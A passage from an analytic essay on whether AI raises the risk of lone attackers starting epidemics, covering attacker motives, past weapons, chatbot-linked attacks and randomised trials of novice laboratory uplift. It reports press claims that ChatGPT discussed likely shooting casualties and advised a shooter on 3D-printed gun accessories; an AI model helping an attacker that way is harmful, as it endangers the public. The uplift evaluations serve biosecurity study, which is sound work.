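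Other shocking events have had less effect. *Copycats in Pilot Aircraft-Assisted Suicides after the Germanwings Incident* found that suicides made up 0.66% of fatal crashes in the United States in the two years after the incident, compared with 0.46% in the five years before. The 0.66% represents only three crashes, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Righetti cites research that found no sign that COVID-19 had made al-Qaeda or the Islamic State think more about biological weapons. A successful deliberate epidemic might have more effect, because it would show that an attacker could cause one.

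Waves like these change rates by a factor of perhaps three to six. A change that large matters a lot to a police force, but the choice of reference class affects the estimate far more, since the highest rate in the first table is more than 600 times the lowest.

In an appendix, Righetti averages the results of his methods and gets 0.001 per million people a year, with a 90% interval from 0.0002 to 0.02. At the central rate, there would be eight attempts a year if all eight billion people were able. The ricin comparison suggests multiplying that rate by 30, which gives 0.03 per million, the rate his model uses for science and engineering graduates. Even with everyone able, that would mean 240 attempts a year, about a quarter of the thousand in the earlier example.

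## Whether means or will has kept attacks rare

Hardly anyone could start an epidemic today, so estimates of how many people want to cause mass death can't be used to distinguish people who lack the will from those who would try if they saw a way to succeed. Making weapons easier to get will change little if attacks have been rare for lack of will, but if they have been rare for lack of means, the past rate of attacks is a poor guide to the rate once weapons are easier to get.

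Sceptics can point out that people rarely use the ordinary means of killing available to them. Tens of millions of Americans own guns, but public mass shootings run at about 0.015 per million people a year, or roughly five a year nationwide. Lorries had been on the roads for about a century when a driver killed 86 people with one in Nice in 2016. Access to lorries can't explain why such attacks happen in some years and not in others, and almost no one who could copy them does.

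The argument that a lack of means has kept attacks rare starts from how few people could have made an epidemic weapon. Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* reports two specialists' estimates of how many Americans have the resources to misuse viral genomes. One specialist's figures give a range of 9,000 to 30,000 people. The other's give 40 to 70, partly because he thought very few people could use a laboratory unnoticed for long enough.

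If these people were as likely to attack as airline pilots are to crash on purpose, at 0.3 per million a year, 30,000 of them would make one attempt about every 110 years on average, and 70 of them would make one every nearly 50,000 years. On either estimate of their number, several decades without an attack would be unsurprising. The absence of epidemic attacks is therefore very weak evidence about will, and sceptics have to rely on what people do with weapons they can already get.

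### Why choose a harder weapon

Sceptics mainly argue that attackers would choose other weapons over biological ones. A person who wants to kill will usually pick whatever is most likely to work, and the biosecurity practitioners whom Olvera interviewed think that is almost never a disease. An attacker can't control when an epidemic spreads or whom it reaches. Bombs, guns and chemical weapons are cheaper, quicker and more predictable. AI makes those weapons easier to use as well, so it may not make biological weapons relatively more attractive.

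Suppose somebody has a 30% chance of killing ten people with a bomb and a 0.01% chance of starting an epidemic that kills a million. An AI system then doubles the chance of success with the bomb to 60% and raises the chance of starting the epidemic a hundredfold to 1%. Anyone who mainly wants to avoid failure will still choose the bomb, even though AI has helped far more with the epidemic.

But somebody who wanted the highest expected number of deaths would have preferred the epidemic even before AI, because it offered 100 expected deaths against the bomb's three. If real attackers have faced similar odds, their preference for guns and bombs suggests that they care more about certainty, speed or choosing their victims than about the expected death toll, and so would be slow to switch weapons.

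Jeff Kaufman (2023), who works on detecting engineered pandemics, argues in *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks* that more accessible weapons would attract a different kind of attacker. He accepts that the record of small biological attacks looks reassuring, but he expects the future to differ because past attackers mostly used terror as a political tool. Someone who thinks the planet would be better off without humans, or who wants to end all suffering, has had no reason to attack anyone, because a bombing would cause misery without bringing the goal any closer. Once one person could plausibly kill everyone, people with these beliefs would have a reason to act.

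This directly answers the substitution argument, because someone who wants extinction can't achieve it with a gun instead of an epidemic. It also explains why nobody would have noticed these people. Kaufman thinks such views are unusually common among engineering-minded people who trust moral calculations, and that some of them could work carefully and secretly for years. He gives no count to support either claim.

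Some attacks are evidence against Kaufman's view. Eric Harris, who wrote about hating humanity, carried out a school shooting. In May 2025 a man who believed it was wrong to bring people into the world set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. Both were willing to carry out an attack that couldn't come close to ending humanity. Kaufman could reply that we know about these men only because they attacked, and that others with the same beliefs stayed home because they saw no point in a small attack. That is possible, but people who stayed home for that reason are very hard to count.

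Kaufman's argument also depends on the weapon being extremely deadly. An epidemic that would kill a few million people shouldn't tempt anyone who regards partial destruction as pointless suffering. So AI would bring in the people he fears only if the capability it spread was already close to the worst imaginable, or if AI also increased the maximum harm an attacker could cause.

### Dynamite, rifles and lorries

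Earlier weapons offer a partial test of whether new means create new attackers. The security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin studied two of them in her book *Power to the People*. *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021) contains reviews of the book and Cronin's defense of it. Cronin distinguishes closed technologies, such as nuclear weapons, which governments keep to themselves, from open ones, which anyone can buy, alter and put to new uses.

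Dynamite was openly available almost from the start. Alfred Nobel meant it for industry and tried to control it through patents and his own factories, but competitors soon sold as many as 125 varieties. Governments hesitated to restrict something that miners and railway builders relied on, even after a wave of accidents and attacks. Armies found it unsuitable for artillery, so terrorists were ahead of them in using it for small bombs. Russian revolutionaries, Irish nationalists and the international anarchist movement all used it.

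The timing of the anarchist bombings gives some support to the view that a lack of means kept attacks rare, because people had the idea before they had a cheap and portable way to act on it. Cronin traces "propaganda of the deed", the idea that violence would spread a political message better than words, to the Italian revolutionary Carlo Pisacane in 1857. Nobel patented dynamite ten years later, and the anarchist bombing campaigns followed.

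However, Cronin also found that several rival explosives never caught on as dynamite did. Price, simplicity and fame seem to have mattered as well as power. Huge numbers of workers handled dynamite every day and never attacked anyone, so access alone can't have made many people violent.

Jennifer Spindel, one of the reviewers, asks why particular ideologies took hold when they did, which a history of weapons can't explain. Randall Law, who introduces the reviews, objects that the model of terrorism's history Cronin uses leaves out the largest terrorist campaign of the nineteenth century, that of the Ku Klux Klan and other white supremacists after the American Civil War. Lynching needed no new technology, so if Law is right about that campaign's size, the century's worst terrorism depended on how many people were willing to take part, and on officials who joined in or let it happen.

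Cronin's other case, the Kalashnikov rifle, began as a closed technology. The Soviet Union kept it secret for years, then began supplying it to allies in the 1950s, who made their own. Rebels won 34.9% of their wars against states between 1900 and 1949, and 55% after 1950. Cronin thinks the rifle was one cause of this increase, but not the only one. She also cites an estimate that Kalashnikovs kill a quarter of a million people a year.

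Most of those deaths presumably come from wars and organised crime, so the rifle is better evidence about groups than about individuals. Cheap rifles strengthen whoever can assemble many people to carry them. An epidemic weapon could spread from one release without an army, so the number of individuals who would use one cannot be inferred from rifles or dynamite.

Generalizing from these weapons to AI is also a stretch. A review from Air University Press points out that dynamite and the Kalashnikov were lethal by design, and calls it a significant leap to treat 3D printers, social media and civilian drones the same way. A chatbot is even less like a weapon, because its user has to turn the advice into something that works.

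Cronin expects terrorists to adopt drones, robotics and other digital technologies, though experts usually say they are conservative and stick to guns and bombs. An American physics student planned to attack the Pentagon with a remote-controlled aircraft as early as 2011. But Spindel notes that a recruiter for the Islamic State spent up to seven hours a day on Skype with one young woman. Recruiters wouldn't need to work so hard if willing people were plentiful and only the technology had been missing.

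### Educated attackers

Counterexamples to Amodei's view that capable people rarely want mass death are easy to find. One is the physics student, and another is Émile Henry, who bombed a busy Paris restaurant in 1894, attacking people with no direct connection to the poverty he was protesting. *The Dynamite Club*, Luhrssen's review of John Merriman's history of the case, describes Henry as a disgruntled middle-class intellectual. These cases prove that educated people can be willing to kill strangers, but they can't show whether educated people are more or less willing than others.

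Among Righetti's 13 individuals who sought biological agents, at least half of those whose education is known had a degree. He estimates that people without a scientific education outnumber science and engineering graduates by about ten to one. If about half the cases came from each group, a rough comparison suggests that graduates were about ten times as likely to try.

That is the opposite of what Amodei's theory predicts. He replies that difficult attacks select for skilled people, but this explains successful attacks better than Righetti's cases, which include people who tried and failed. The reply still has some force, since untrained people may never attempt something they expect to fail at. With only 13 cases, the ratio would also change considerably if a few uneducated people had gone unnoticed.

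The lack of mass killings by specialists doesn't settle the question either. If 30,000 Americans have had the ability for 25 years, that makes 750,000 person-years. Even at four attempts per million people a year, more than ten times the pilots' rate, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no attempts. So the record is consistent with specialists being much more dangerous than the general population, or with almost all of them being harmless.

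### How long attackers keep going

The dispute so far treats will as something a person either has or lacks. In practice, an attacker may be willing to spend a month on a plan but not a year. Righetti estimates how many would continue, counting only people who have already put in one month of effort:

| Months of effort | Share still going | 90% interval | Median in a survey of experts and forecasters |
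| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 32% | 20–60% | about 35% |
| 6 | 16% | 7–40% | about 15% |
| 12 | 8% | 2–30% | about 5% |
| 24 | 4% | 1–20% | about 1% |

The share is roughly one divided by the length of the project in months, so it halves each time the length doubles. Righetti combined the survey with case studies of plots and research on how attackers prepare. In that research, which mostly concerns shootings and explosives, about half of lone attackers did something comparable to firearms training, and about a quarter did something comparable to raising money. As a check, he also looked at how long people keep to diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships, though he admits these are very different activities.

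These figures imply that making a project easier would lead more people to finish it, even if nobody's wishes changed. Suppose 1,000 people have spent a month on a project that takes a year. About 80 of them would still be working on it at the end. If AI cut the project to three months, about 320 would reach the end, four times as many. The increase would be tenfold at the low ends of both intervals and twofold at the high ends.

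The median respondent in the survey gave a science or engineering graduate a 0.8% chance of succeeding in the laboratory after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year. With Righetti's shares, about ten of the 1,000 starters would succeed, more than half of them after working for at least a year. If AI enabled people to reach the 7% chance in three months, about 22 would succeed, even if it made no one more determined and didn't improve the chances of those who would have worked for a year anyway.

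Righetti draws a more cautious lesson from the same numbers. Since most novices would stop within three to six months, an AI system would have to speed up the work a great deal to help more than the few who persist. He also suggests that people may give up because easier weapons are available, which is a form of substitution. Someone who abandons a biological project after two months might turn to a gun, and AI could prevent that switch by making the biological project go better.

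The estimate assumes that all kinds of actor are equally persistent, but an actor's will to continue depends partly on their means. Righetti notes that biologists might continue for longer because they expect to succeed. Novices with an encouraging AI adviser might also continue for longer, whether or not the encouragement is justified.

### Attackers who consulted chatbots

Enough people who consulted chatbots have carried out attacks since 2025 that we can see how they used the help. None of the attackers in the table used a biological weapon.

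| Attack | Weapon | Deaths, excluding the attacker | Evidence that the attacker used a chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | Vehicle bomb | 0 | Police statement |
| Florida State University, April 2025 | Gun | 2 | Press analysis of the suspect's chat logs |
| Palm Springs, May 2025 | Car bomb | 0 | FBI allegation in a case against another man |
| Pirkkala, Finland, May 2025 | Knife | 0 | Allegation at a British public inquiry |
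| Tumbler Ridge, Canada, February 2026 | Guns | 8 | OpenAI confirmed two accounts; the press reported what was in them |

An army special forces soldier shot himself and blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. According to *Overlooking the obvious*, a Breaking Defense opinion article, law enforcement described it as the first known incident in which someone used ChatGPT to build an explosive device. Because the attacker died, no court has examined how much the chatbot contributed. He had years of military training, so it isn't clear that he needed much help.

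The Palm Springs bomber also died, and four other people were injured. The FBI accused another man of supplying him with materials, and alleged in the criminal complaint that the bomber had used an AI chat program to research explosives. The accused man died in custody before the evidence could be tested at trial. The bomber's beliefs were close to those Kaufman worries about, but he attacked a single building.

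The Tumbler Ridge shooting has the most detailed public record, though much of it comes from the press. An 18-year-old killed her mother and brother at home, then six people at a school. According to a letter from OpenAI reported by CP24 (2026), the company had banned one of her accounts before the attack and found another only after police named her. It hadn't told the police about the banned account. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge documents reveal school shooter was ‘obsessed’ with guns* describes court documents confirming that police knew she had mental health problems and was fascinated by firearms, but what she wrote to the chatbot is redacted in the released versions.

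The content of the chats comes from Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026), whose reporter reviewed material from the chat history and spoke to unnamed sources. The article says ChatGPT discussed the likely casualties of a shooting with the shooter and advised her on gun accessories she was 3D-printing. OpenAI didn't respond to the magazine's questions. The police would say only that they had used legal means to get relevant information from online platforms and that the companies had complied, according to CityNews' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026), which covered an earlier Mother Jones report.

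The shooter may also have had a human adviser. The FBI has accused a person in Washington State of giving the shooter advice and money over the six months before the attack, mostly through daily online messages. The accused has pleaded not guilty. According to the FBI's complaint, the accused said that the shooter used some of the 3D-printed items in the attack. The complaint doesn't mention ChatGPT. If its allegations are true, it will be hard to tell which help came from the chatbot and which from a person.

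AI probably didn't change the choice of weapon at Tumbler Ridge. The shooter was already obsessed with guns, and police had seized guns from her home and later returned them. It is less clear whether AI increased the number of deaths, because larger or more reliable magazines could have made the attack worse. A coroner's inquest will examine the role of AI, how the shooter got her weapons, and what mental health care was available (JURIST, *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). British Columbia is also suing OpenAI (CityNews, *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’*, 2026).

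Newer cases are even harder to judge. *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026), from ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, analyses twelve violent plots in Europe and North America in which chatbots played a part. It opens with the case of a Montreal teenager whom police arrested in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack. Police allege he may have used AI to plan it, but have released few details.

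The largest count comes from evidence to the Southport Inquiry, which the British government set up after a teenager murdered three girls in 2024. Head Topics' *Southport Inquiry* reports a list of more than 30 cases worldwide in which AI assisted attackers, with more than 70 deaths in total. That is only about two deaths per case, and AI may not have caused any of them. Brian Fishman, a policy head at OpenAI, told the inquiry that the number of cases wasn't surprising because ChatGPT is by far the most widely used chatbot. OpenAI benefits from this explanation, but it is correct. As more people use chatbots, more attackers will have used one, even if it made no difference to what they did.

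The list also includes organised groups, so low-resource attackers aren't the only ones gaining from AI. One entry is a November 2025 attack in Delhi, linked to al-Qaeda, in which an engineer reportedly used ChatGPT and YouTube to research explosives. ICCT describes interviews in which members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, said they used chatbots a lot, including to make their bombs more powerful.

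These cases fit the substitution argument, because people who already wanted to kill used familiar weapons and asked for help with them. But they are a weak test of it, because none of the attackers had an easy biological option to turn down. Even if one in ten would have preferred to start an epidemic had it been simple, the list of cases might look the same.

The greater danger so far may be that AI makes ordinary attacks deadlier. Breaking Defense compares the Boston Marathon bombing, which by its count killed five people, with the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168, and attributes much of the difference to knowledge, planning and logistics. Even if AI made attacks like Boston as deadly as Oklahoma City, each would kill about 160 more people. It would take more than 6,000 such attacks to add as many deaths as one epidemic that killed a million.

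## How much AI helps people without training

AI probably has to raise novices' chance of success a great deal for them to account for most of the expected harm. Whether AI can do this depends largely on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that Aum Shinrikyo's scientists lacked when they tried to grow bacteria. If people can get that skill only from practice and mentors, a novice could still be unable to do the work even with a perfect explanation of every step.

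### Knowledge that is hard to write down

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who recorded oral histories of Cold War weapons programmes, is the best-known defender of this argument. She sees acquiring the necessary knowledge as the obstacle to a biological weapon, according to a summary by George Mason University (2024), where she is a professor. Scientists learn much of it from one another, and even a thorough understanding of civilian biology doesn't easily turn into skill with weapons. New tools don't solve the problem, because they create difficulties that require new expertise. She also studied state programmes, and her Hear This Idea interview, *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, covers failures by some that had plenty of resources.

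Delicate laboratory work also depends on manual skill and trained senses. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that people learn these from mentors, not from reading. In *Bio hazards*, a feature on AI and bioterrorism, Ouagrham-Gormley points out that someone who needs a model's help won't know when its advice is bad.

*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* makes the broader objection that assessments of AI give too much weight to knowledge that people can write down. Developing a weapon also requires coordinating many stages of work and building a lasting organisation of people and equipment. This is a strong objection to the idea that AI could give someone the ability to run a weapons programme, but a weaker one to the idea that AI could help a lone attacker who wants to make a single release and doesn't need a lasting organisation.

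Some tacit knowledge had become easier to get before chatbots existed. Revill and Jefferson (2014), in *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime*, argued that information and communications technology had already eroded parts of it. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further. They and their co-authors work at SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risks, and they object to treating very different skills as one barrier. Their estimates of how long each takes to learn range from days to years:

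| Skill | Time to learn |
| --- | --- |
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

The difference matters because few attackers would persist for years. On Righetti's figures, about a third of people who have put in one month of effort would still be working after three months, but only 4% after two years.

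Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a barrier, but they claim that the simplest route to harm needs only basic skills. Outsiders can't easily check that claim, because the details would be dangerous to publish. To show that basic skills are attainable, they cite the roughly 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that American universities awarded in 2022. But most of those students had teachers, and a lone attacker wouldn't have one.

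An AI model might replace the teacher. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, interviewed for Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, sees a stark difference between getting all the information in one answer and searching for the pieces, probably without success. Models also do well on written questions about experiments that have gone wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22% on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61%. A good score shows that a model can diagnose a problem from a description, but a novice may not know which details to describe.

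### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of whether AI helps novices do the physical work. Active Site, a non-profit, ran the trial between June and August 2025, and Righetti was one of the paper's two senior authors.

The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so they probably knew more biology than a typical member of the public. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Everybody had four hours of training in using AI before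 learning which group they were in.

Participants had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks, or 156 hours. They worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and left them to pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. Participants could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

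The main outcome was whether people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless laboratory virus. Slightly fewer people did so with AI than without it.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 |
| Grew cells successfully | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 1.25 |
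| Grew cells, among those who attended at least 35 sessions | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 |

AI seems to have helped most with growing cells. If it had no effect, a gap at least as large as the one in the second row would occur by chance about 6% of the time. For the people who attended regularly, the figure is 2.5%. The AI group also finished this task about six days earlier. However, the researchers compared several tasks, which makes it more likely that at least one would show a large gap by chance.

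The control group's results count against the strongest version of the tacit-knowledge argument. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard without a mentor, but more than half of the people with only the internet succeeded, and five of them completed all three core tasks. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. People can evidently learn some skills that are hard to put into words from video, which was already free to everyone, so AI has less to add.

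### What the trial could detect

The trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect on the three core tasks together. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. In a separate survey, experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. The actual completion rates were so low that the main result depends on nine people.

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real improvement. It had only a 36% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a rise to about 17%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The rise of ten percentage points that Righetti assumes for novices in his model of epidemic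 risk falls just inside that range.

A fivefold or tenfold improvement on these tasks would have been hard to miss. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* similarly concludes only that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect".

Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. They hadn't planned this analysis before the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a planned result. But it agrees with the participants' partial progress. The researchers tracked 22 intermediate steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached each one, except for the final step of assembling DNA.

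Small gains on single tasks could compound into a large gain over a whole project. If the three core tasks were independent and AI made success at each 1.4 times as likely, completing all three would become about 2.7 times as likely. With seven such tasks, completing them all would become about ten times as likely, enough to reverse the ranking of novices and groups in the opening example.

The trial offers little support for that kind of multiplication. The statistical model estimates a gain of only 1.32 times for completing all three core tasks, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. One likely reason is that people who do well at one task tend to do well at the others.

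Suppose 55 of 100 novices can grow cells, but only seven can complete every step. If AI teaches another 14 to grow cells but none of them can assemble the DNA, the number who can complete every step remains seven. A person working alone has to get through the hardest step, so help with the easier ones makes little difference until AI also helps with that one.

The trial also left out some of the difficulties of a real project. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to find their own materials, and never had to combine the tasks into one project. A real novice would face these problems with or without AI. But a real attacker could work for longer than 156 hours, and the trial's rules kept participants from studying the tasks at home.

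### Wrong advice

The low success rates might mean that novices lacked practical skill, or that the models gave them bad advice. Better models could fix bad advice much more easily than a lack of skill. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and other researchers from SecureBio and the think tank RAND tried to distinguish between these explanations by reading participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models.

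In the DNA task, participants first have to work out which materials and method to use, which takes no manual skill. Sixty people in the AI group got as far as requesting materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) succeeded in the laboratory, which suggested that hands-on work was the main problem.

But many of the 56 had requested several materials and went on to use the wrong ones. By their last attempt, 27 of the 60 were using the wrong materials and another four were using the wrong method. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

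If all 60 had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose workable plans may also have been better at lab work. Even so, mistakes made before the lab work began seem to explain much of the low success rate.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly worded questions better. This is a good reason to expect more uplift from newer models, but it doesn't show how much more. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with models from 2026, so the best evidence about physical work comes from models well over a year old.

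### Computer tasks

AI has helped novices much more with work they can do on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave difficult biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten had no scientific background and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific or technical training and could program. They did longer tasks of up to 13 hours, usually only one each.

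In one study, AI raised novices' accuracy about three and a half times, from about 5% to just over 17%. The study's figure of "4.16 times more accurate" is an odds ratio, which is the odds of a right answer with AI divided by the odds without it. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, while experts without AI scored 22%.

AI made no clear difference on one long virology task, where participants scored 58% without it and 53% with it. Both groups had received the scientific paper that explained the central method, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of AI's advantage. If so, much of AI's help on other tasks may have come from finding and digesting the right source. The evidence is weak, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to answer.

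AI roughly tripled accuracy on the computer tasks, but the central estimate for a laboratory task was only a factor of 1.4. Better models can't explain that gap, because participants in both studies used models from the same period, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. A written question usually contains everything needed to answer it, whereas someone in a laboratory has to notice what matters and then act on the answer by hand.

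Novices also didn't get the most out of the models. On most of the computer tests, the best model did better alone than people did with its help. On one molecular biology test, models scored 49% and assisted novices scored 25%. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, and people who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells. Novices may therefore get some of the uplift they missed in 2025 as people become better at using AI, even if the models don't improve.

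Newer tests come closer to laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks in which AI interprets raw results, including ambiguous images and failed experiments. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Turner (2026) describes a test in which a model carried out weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms without human guidance. If AI could run a real automated laboratory, a novice's lack of practical skill would matter less. But the simulated facility was advanced and well-resourced, and a low-resource attacker wouldn't have one like it.

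### What the developers say their models have reached

According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background to develop biological weapons. The companies had to decide before anyone had measured this effect in a laboratory, so their precautions do not show that the models had it.

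OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability in biology is that a model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. In 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High as a precaution, while stating that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this. It made the same decision for GPT-5. The trial shows why such a decision can be reasonable without proof of harm. Its results are consistent with no effect, but they don't rule out a doubling of the completion rate.

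OpenAI's wording has since become firmer. In July 2026, OpenAI was still "treating" its new models as High, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). For GPT-Rosalind-5.5, its model specialised for biology, OpenAI wrote that the model's evaluation results met the threshold for High but not for Critical, the next level. In November, it concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol also meet the High threshold, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

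The firmer wording doesn't seem to reflect a sudden jump in ability. The blogger thezvi notes that scores on OpenAI's High-level biology tests had fallen slightly. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found "mixed changes relative to earlier models" and no distinct step change in biological capability.

None of the GPT-6.2 tests that Turner quotes compares novices who have the model with novices who don't. In the closest test, two pandemic experts played an attacker without specialist knowledge who was looking for ideas, and they found the model weak at inventing new threats. That is mildly reassuring about how severe the harm could get, but a novice who wants to copy a known method doesn't need new ideas.

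Anthropic did use evidence from novices when deciding to place Claude Opus 4 under its stricter AI Safety Level 3 protections. Zhang and colleagues describe internal trials in which Claude models gave participants notable uplift on acquiring biological weapons. They also warn that earlier uplift studies were very small, some with only eight to ten participants. Google DeepMind's estimates for Gemini 3 Pro are highly uncertain.

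In the interview *AI designs genomes from scratch & outperforms virologists at lab work*, Richard Moulange argues that attackers of middling ability are the real danger. He thinks companies and researchers have paid too much attention to novices, partly because undergraduates are cheap and easy to recruit. The laboratory trial gives his view some indirect support. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained people may get more from the same model because they can judge its answers and ask better questions. But the trial didn't include trained people, so they couldn't compare the two groups.

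### A few determined users

An average over 77 students could hide a large effect on a few of them. Suppose novices have a 5% chance of completing a project, and AI raises that chance to 60% for five in every 100 but doesn't help the other 95. The average then rises only to 7.75%. In a trial with 77 people in each group, that would mean about six successes with AI and four without, a difference too small to distinguish from luck. But if those five are also the people most likely to persist with an attack, the twelvefold increase in their chance of completing the project matters more than the average.

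In the trial, AI's effect on growing cells didn't clearly vary with participants' reasoning ability or their experience of biology or AI. But the trial was small, so these comparisons could have missed even large differences, and there were too few successes on the harder tasks to repeat the comparisons there. The researchers also didn't test whether determination made a difference. Participants earned an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the study, which is a poor substitute for an attacker's motive.

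The finding that heavier users did no better is also hard to interpret. People who were struggling may have asked more questions, which could hide a real benefit. Determination could also reduce how much AI helps, since a very persistent person might learn the necessary skills from videos and books.

One way to find out would be to recruit people who have already shown they can stick with a long project, teach them to use AI well, and then randomly assign half to work without it. Paying them by results would bring their incentives closer to an attacker's. Another way is to have each person do similar tasks with and without AI, as Zhang and colleagues did with their ten participants from outside science. Researchers could then compare the same person's results in both conditions, which they can't do in an ordinary trial. Skills learned on the first task would carry over to the second, so half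 the participants would need to start with AI and half without.

Larger trials would also help. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% completion rate, a trial would need at least 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as in the 2025 trial. That trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. If costs rose in proportion, a trial that size would cost about $6 million. METR suggests that AI companies could pool money to pay for such trials.

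Even if AI made novices much more successful in the laboratory, the danger wouldn't necessarily rise as much. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters predicted the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. A smaller increase makes sense, because novices are only one possible cause of an outbreak, and someone who succeeds in the laboratory must still want to cause harm and be able to carry out an attack.

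## An estimate for epidemics started by lone attackers

A laboratory trial can measure how many more people succeed with AI, but not how many more epidemics would follow. Righetti built a model to estimate that. It covers lone attackers who make a known virus and release it, and defines an epidemic as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. It leaves out organised groups, states, accidents and diseases that don't spread from person to person.

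The model multiplies six factors:

**Expected deaths a year = people × laboratory success × operational success × intent × escalation × deaths per epidemic**

He estimates the first four separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering, and everyone else who could afford the equipment. The biologists are skilled individuals, and the other two groups are novices.

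### The six factors

Righetti started his count of people with the roughly 435,000 science and engineering bachelor's degrees that American universities award each year. He multiplied this by 25 graduating years, by 0.6 for the share of graduates who could afford the equipment, and by 3.5 to scale from the United States to the world. That makes about 23 million people, which he rounded to 20 million. The same method gives roughly 100,000 biologists, a figure he raised to 150,000 after checking it against private sources.

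Laboratory success is the share of a group who could make the virus if they had the equipment and nobody stopped them. It accounts for people who give up early, using the persistence estimates described earlier. The experts he interviewed disagreed widely. Some thought that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle to reproduce a virus outside their specialty, while others thought most novices could do it with online resources and courses. The only earlier published estimate he found, by Rose and colleagues in 2024, gave highly skilled individuals a 55–75% chance and novices 0–5%. A survey of experts and forecasters implied about 11% for biologists and 1% for graduates. He chose 20% for biologists and 1% for graduates.

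Someone who can do the laboratory work still has to set up a working laboratory, avoid the police and release the virus. Righetti calls this operational success. He thinks about 20% of all novices would manage it, but he uses a higher figure because a novice who can make a virus is probably unusually capable. He gives biologists about twice the novices' chance, since they can more easily explain what they are doing. His intent rates, which come from the reference classes discussed earlier, are also highest for biologists.

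Escalation is the chance that a release kills at least 10,000 people. His figure of about 20% rests on three rough guesses, which multiply to 16%: a 40% chance that any known virus design could start an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker picks one that could, and an 80% chance that it then spreads. The first guess applies to all attackers at once, so if no known design could start an epidemic, they all fail, however many try. Survey respondents split into two camps on whether such a design exists.

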